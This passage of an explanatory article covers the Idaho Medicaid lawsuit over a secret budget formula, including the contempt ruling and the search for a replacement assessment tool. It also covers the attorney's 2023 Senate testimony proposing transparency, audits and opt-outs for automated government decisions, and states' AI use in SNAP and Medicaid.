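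The new system may have had problems besides secrecy. Eppink told the Senate that, according to early data, budgets would only "somewhat" meet the needs of 23% of people in one group and would not meet the needs of another 23% at all. Idaho never put the system into use, so nobody knows whether the department would have corrected these shortfalls.

### Contempt and the search for a new instrument

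By then the department had missed a June 2022 court deadline, and the plaintiffs asked Winmill to hold it in contempt. He did so on 31 March 2025, though the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) describes the department's claim to have substantially complied as "a close call".

Winmill's account of the manual dispute is more favorable to the state than Eppink's. Eppink had testified that the department chose another black box after people at a meeting had made clear that transparency was essential. Winmill found that a working group, which included the class's lawyers, had compared three instruments before the department chose the SIS-A, and that nobody seemed to have foreseen trouble over the manual. He concluded that the department had acted reasonably in choosing it.

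Winmill faulted the department for postponing the new assessment tool until March 2024. Idaho had accepted extra federal Medicaid money during the pandemic, and the department said that the conditions on that money, which expired that month, would have forced it to run the old and new assessments side by side. Winmill thought the wish to avoid running two systems was understandable, but the department had not looked for money to do it and had not asked him to move the deadline.

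The modest penalty required the state to pay the class's lawyers for one year of monitoring. The plaintiffs had also asked that, in the meantime, the department use the old formula only for participants who chose it. Winmill refused because he thought the change would delay the new tool. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole state agencies.

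He had already ordered the appointment of a special master in November 2024. A special master helps the parties carry out a court's orders and reports to the judge. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *ICDD signs on to DRI Statement on the Department of Justice Memorandum* gives 11 December as the date he appointed Ruby Moore, the head of a disability advocacy organisation in Georgia. Moore's job includes helping to find an instrument that participants can understand and asking them what they think of it.

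In September 2025 the state scheduled two online sessions on how it would choose the assessment tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The department's undated page on the lawsuit still names the SIS-A as the replacement, but that plan has been dropped. It is unclear whether Idaho chose another tool in 2026. On its case page, last updated on 25 November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho lists the lawsuit as "Won" and reports that Medicaid has yet to put a fair system in place.

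## Later practice and the case for regulating automated decisions

Eppink kept working on both *K.W.* and *Tucker* after stepping down as legal director. By May 2023 Eppink was of counsel to the ACLU of Idaho, meaning a lawyer with a continuing tie to the organisation but not on its regular staff. Eppink had co-founded Wrest Collective, a nonprofit law firm in Boise, and told the Senate that this was now the "principal practice". The community funds the firm, which charges clients on a sliding scale based on what they can afford.

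Idaho Legal Aid charges nothing, but its income limit can leave someone who earns slightly more without a lawyer. Sliding-scale fees suit people in that position. The ACLU of Idaho looks for cases that could change the law for many people, while a firm like Wrest Collective can also take a case that matters mainly to one client.

The funding differs too. Legal aid depends heavily on federal grants, and Idaho Legal Aid Services' *Federal Cuts Force Staff Reductions at Idaho Legal Aid* describes the staff losses when those grants shrink. Wrest Collective has appeared in two class actions, which a programme with Legal Services Corporation money could not do. But a firm that charges poorer clients less needs other income to make up the difference, and Eppink's testimony does not give its fees, budget or number of clients, so it is hard to tell how many people the model can serve.

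In late 2024 Boise State Public Radio named Eppink as a lead attorney in *Tucker*, and in November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho still listed the firm, which it spells "W/rest Collective", as working on *K.W.* without a fee. Eppink is probably still at the firm, but neither source confirms this or shows whether the of counsel role continues.

### The Roberts claim

On 19 May 2023, three days after Eppink testified, federal agents shot Brooks Roberts, a wheelchair user who was living with his mother and brother in a camper in Idaho's Payette National Forest. In August, lawyers at Wrest Collective and another Boise firm, Ferguson Durham, filed a claim against the U.S. Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management.

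Ferguson Durham's *Video Shows Local Family Violently Arrested and Severely Injured* (2023) gives the family's account. The three had moved to the forest after their landlord evicted them and they could not find space in a shelter. Undercover agents drew Brooks's brother Timber out of the camper by pretending to need a jump start, then grabbed his broken arm. Brooks heard him shout, thought someone was robbing him and came out with a gun. The agents allegedly shot Brooks in the back without identifying themselves and kept firing after he fell. The shooting left him paralysed from the chest down.

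According to KTVB, the government says that the family was living illegally on public land and that Timber had threatened violence, which was part of the reason for the operation. KIVI-TV's *Federal agents shoot and paralyze man, family suing for $50 million* reports seven shots, while The Independent reports more than ten. The Independent also reported that police sirens went off before the agents fired, though the officers did not directly identify themselves. This matters because the family's case depends partly on whether Brooks could have known who they were.

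The filing was a $50 million tort claim, though the lawyers called it a lawsuit in their announcement. A tort claim is a demand for compensation that a person must send to a federal agency before suing over an injury its employees caused. The announcement doesn't name Eppink, so his part in the case, if any, is unknown. It is also unclear whether the agencies paid, settled or refused the claim.

### Why Eppink asked for regulation

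The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs invited Eppink to its hearing on 16 May because of *K.W.* The ACLU of Idaho described his testimony as the ACLU's first to Congress on AI (*First-ever ACLU congressional testimony on artificial intelligence will highlight secret algorithms*).

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to another Senate panel that a new agency license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to *Oversight of AI* (2023), the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of both hearings. Such a threshold would not cover the spreadsheet that cut Idaho's Medicaid budgets.

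Eppink argued that people in programmes like Medicaid already have well-established rights to due process, transparency and equal protection, but that lawsuits are a poor way to enforce them. "Decades-long class actions by indigent families are not a viable plan," he wrote. People cannot challenge an automated decision system unless they know it exists, and Idaho had not told its participants. They then need a lawyer, experts and a lot of time. *K.W.* concerned a single system in one bureau of a state with about two million people, yet it had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and was still going after 11 years. A late victory also cannot fully make up for care that someone has already lost.

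Eppink wanted federal agencies to write the rules beforehand and check that states follow them. In Medicaid, that job would fall to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers the programme nationally. Because federal money helps pay for Medicaid in every state, CMS can impose a condition on them all at once, while each court order in *K.W.* bound only Idaho.

New rules alone might not have prevented the Idaho case. The Medicaid Act already had a public-inspection requirement, but the department had still called its budget method a trade secret. Idaho needed someone other than a group of disabled plaintiffs to enforce the requirement. Eppink's request for close federal monitoring addresses this problem, and the argument for regulation is much weaker without it.

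### The three proposals

Eppink considered it most important to involve the people affected by an automated decision system in developing, running and assessing it. Eppink explained why in testimony, admitting to having "failed again and again to spot systemic problems" that clients run into every day. Eppink found many of the flaws only through long conversations with people who use the services. The *K.W.* settlement required Idaho to encourage such involvement throughout the design of its new system and to communicate in clear language, and Eppink wanted regulations to require the same elsewhere.

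Idaho's experience supports a modest version of this claim, that consultation can reveal problems officials miss but can't replace a careful reading of the vendor's contract. Participants could describe how a budget cut would affect their lives, but even a working group that included their lawyers did not foresee the dispute over the new assessment manual.

Eppink also proposed regulating automated decisions. Agencies would set standards for deciding whether to automate a decision at all, have independent auditors test the system before and after it goes into use, and decide in advance what would require them to repair it or shut it down. People would receive notice of the system, a way to opt out and a review by an informed human, and they could still go to court if those protections failed.

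The opt-out could be difficult to provide. If a participant rejects the formula, a staff member has to set the budget another way, and an agency that automated the work to save staff time may not have anyone to do it. The testimony doesn't explain how this would work.

Finally, Eppink called for full transparency from when an agency first considers a system until after it stops using it. The people affected and the public would have the same information as the government, including the data, algorithms, instructions and test results. A company's trade secrets could never override a person's right to due process.

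Eppink supported this with a 2017 federal ruling in Texas, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The judge wrote that when an agency makes important decisions using secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Eppink's proposal goes further than that ruling, because it would open the system to the public even if nobody had challenged a decision. It also goes further than the Idaho rulings, which concerned what a person needs to contest a cut.

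All of this would apply to simple formulas as well as to generative AI, which produces text or images. This is probably the most useful part of the testimony for anyone drafting a law. Gibson Dunn's summary calls Idaho's spreadsheet an "AI-based system", but a state with a similar spreadsheet could reasonably argue that a law on "artificial intelligence" doesn't apply to it, even if the spreadsheet cut a person's care by a third.

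### Objections and other witnesses

One badly built system in Idaho doesn't show how common such failures are, but there are similar cases elsewhere. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of Medicaid home care, said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the algorithm reduced hours for thousands of people. The state had not projected the size of the cuts, and for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. In The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025), Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who went through the switch to the algorithm, said that "a person should be there making the decisions".

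Michigan's mistake was even larger. Its unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93%, or more than 20,000, did not involve fraud.

These examples show that the problem is not unique to Idaho, but they can't show how often such systems fail, because people rarely sue over a system that works. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023), another witness at the hearing, described a Social Security Administration pilot that seems to work. It used AI to group similar disability appeals so that staff could learn one area of law at a time. The agency reported that processing time fell by 12% and that appeal judges sent 7.5% fewer cases back to attorneys. Another tool lets judges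 check draft decisions for about 30 kinds of error. These tools help the people deciding cases, whereas Idaho's formula produced a figure that the people affected then had to fight.

Ho's evidence also suggests that Eppink's plan would be hard to carry out. His research team found that 88% of federal agencies had failed to submit required AI plans, and that fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs were going into government. Agencies that cannot meet a planning requirement are unlikely to audit fifty states well. Ho wanted Congress to create better careers for technical staff, and Eppink's proposals would probably depend on that too.

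Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, was more worried about surveillance and censorship than about benefits. He called it "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power". Paul and Eppink both distrusted secret government systems, but Eppink's remedy would give federal agencies more power to supervise the states.

Disclosure can also drive vendors away, as happened in the dispute over Idaho's assessment manual. Eppink described this as a private company holding constitutional rights "hostage". That fairly describes the bargaining position, but participants also had to wait longer for a replacement. An agency could avoid some of these problems by requiring disclosure when it first invites bids, before it has built anything around one company's product. It could also give the documents only to people challenging a decision, under a court order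 that limits copying, but that would not provide the public access Eppink wanted.

At the hearing, Eppink and Senator Alex Padilla suggested that agencies build their own tools. This would make agencies less dependent on vendors, but it would not guarantee openness or quality, as shown by Idaho's original formula, which was also built in-house.

Eppink did not estimate what audits would cost. The experts in *K.W.* cost just over $40,000, about 4% of the roughly $1 million that Nevada has since spent on software to check food assistance cases. A proper audit would need repeating and might cost more, and it would be hard to justify for every minor spreadsheet. But some checks are cheap. If Michigan had reviewed even fifty of MiDAS's fraud findings by hand, it would almost certainly have noticed that most were wrong. A sensible rule would probably require more testing where a mistake could do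 more harm, whatever the technology.

### Federal rules and state practice in 2026

Congress has not enacted the kind of system Eppink proposed. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the departments responsible for Medicaid and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food, to issue guidelines on AI. Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reports that the guidelines covered civil rights, safety and data privacy. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it is unclear how much authority the guidelines still have. The rules that clearly bind the states are mostly older and more general, such as due process and each programme's notice and hearing requirements.

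Trump's tax and spending law has given states a strong reason to automate. Most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. This rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore lower its rate with software that wrongly denies more people, so an audit of the kind Eppink proposed would need to measure wrongful denials separately.

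The same law requires many Medicaid recipients to show that they are working. In November 2026, CMS allowed states to delay that requirement until the end of June 2027 (LaPointe, 2026, *CMS gives states another 6 months to implement Medicaid work requirements*). Some states already use AI-assisted chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility.

Several states use or have bought software that looks for mistakes in SNAP cases. Nevada's software gives possible errors a risk score, and its maker, SAS, reported that it helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product, and Florida approved $4 million for machine learning. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed.

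Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say the software assists staff and doesn't replace their judgement. That is an important difference from a formula that sets a budget, but it only helps if staff have the time and confidence to disagree with the software's output. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told the Michigan Advance that reviewers need to understand the limits of these systems so they don't defer to them too much.

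The news site also asked Michigan whether applicants knew that AI was reviewing their cases. A spokesperson replied that the state tells applicants it may verify their information through data matching and review, but did not mention telling them about AI. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case by mistake.
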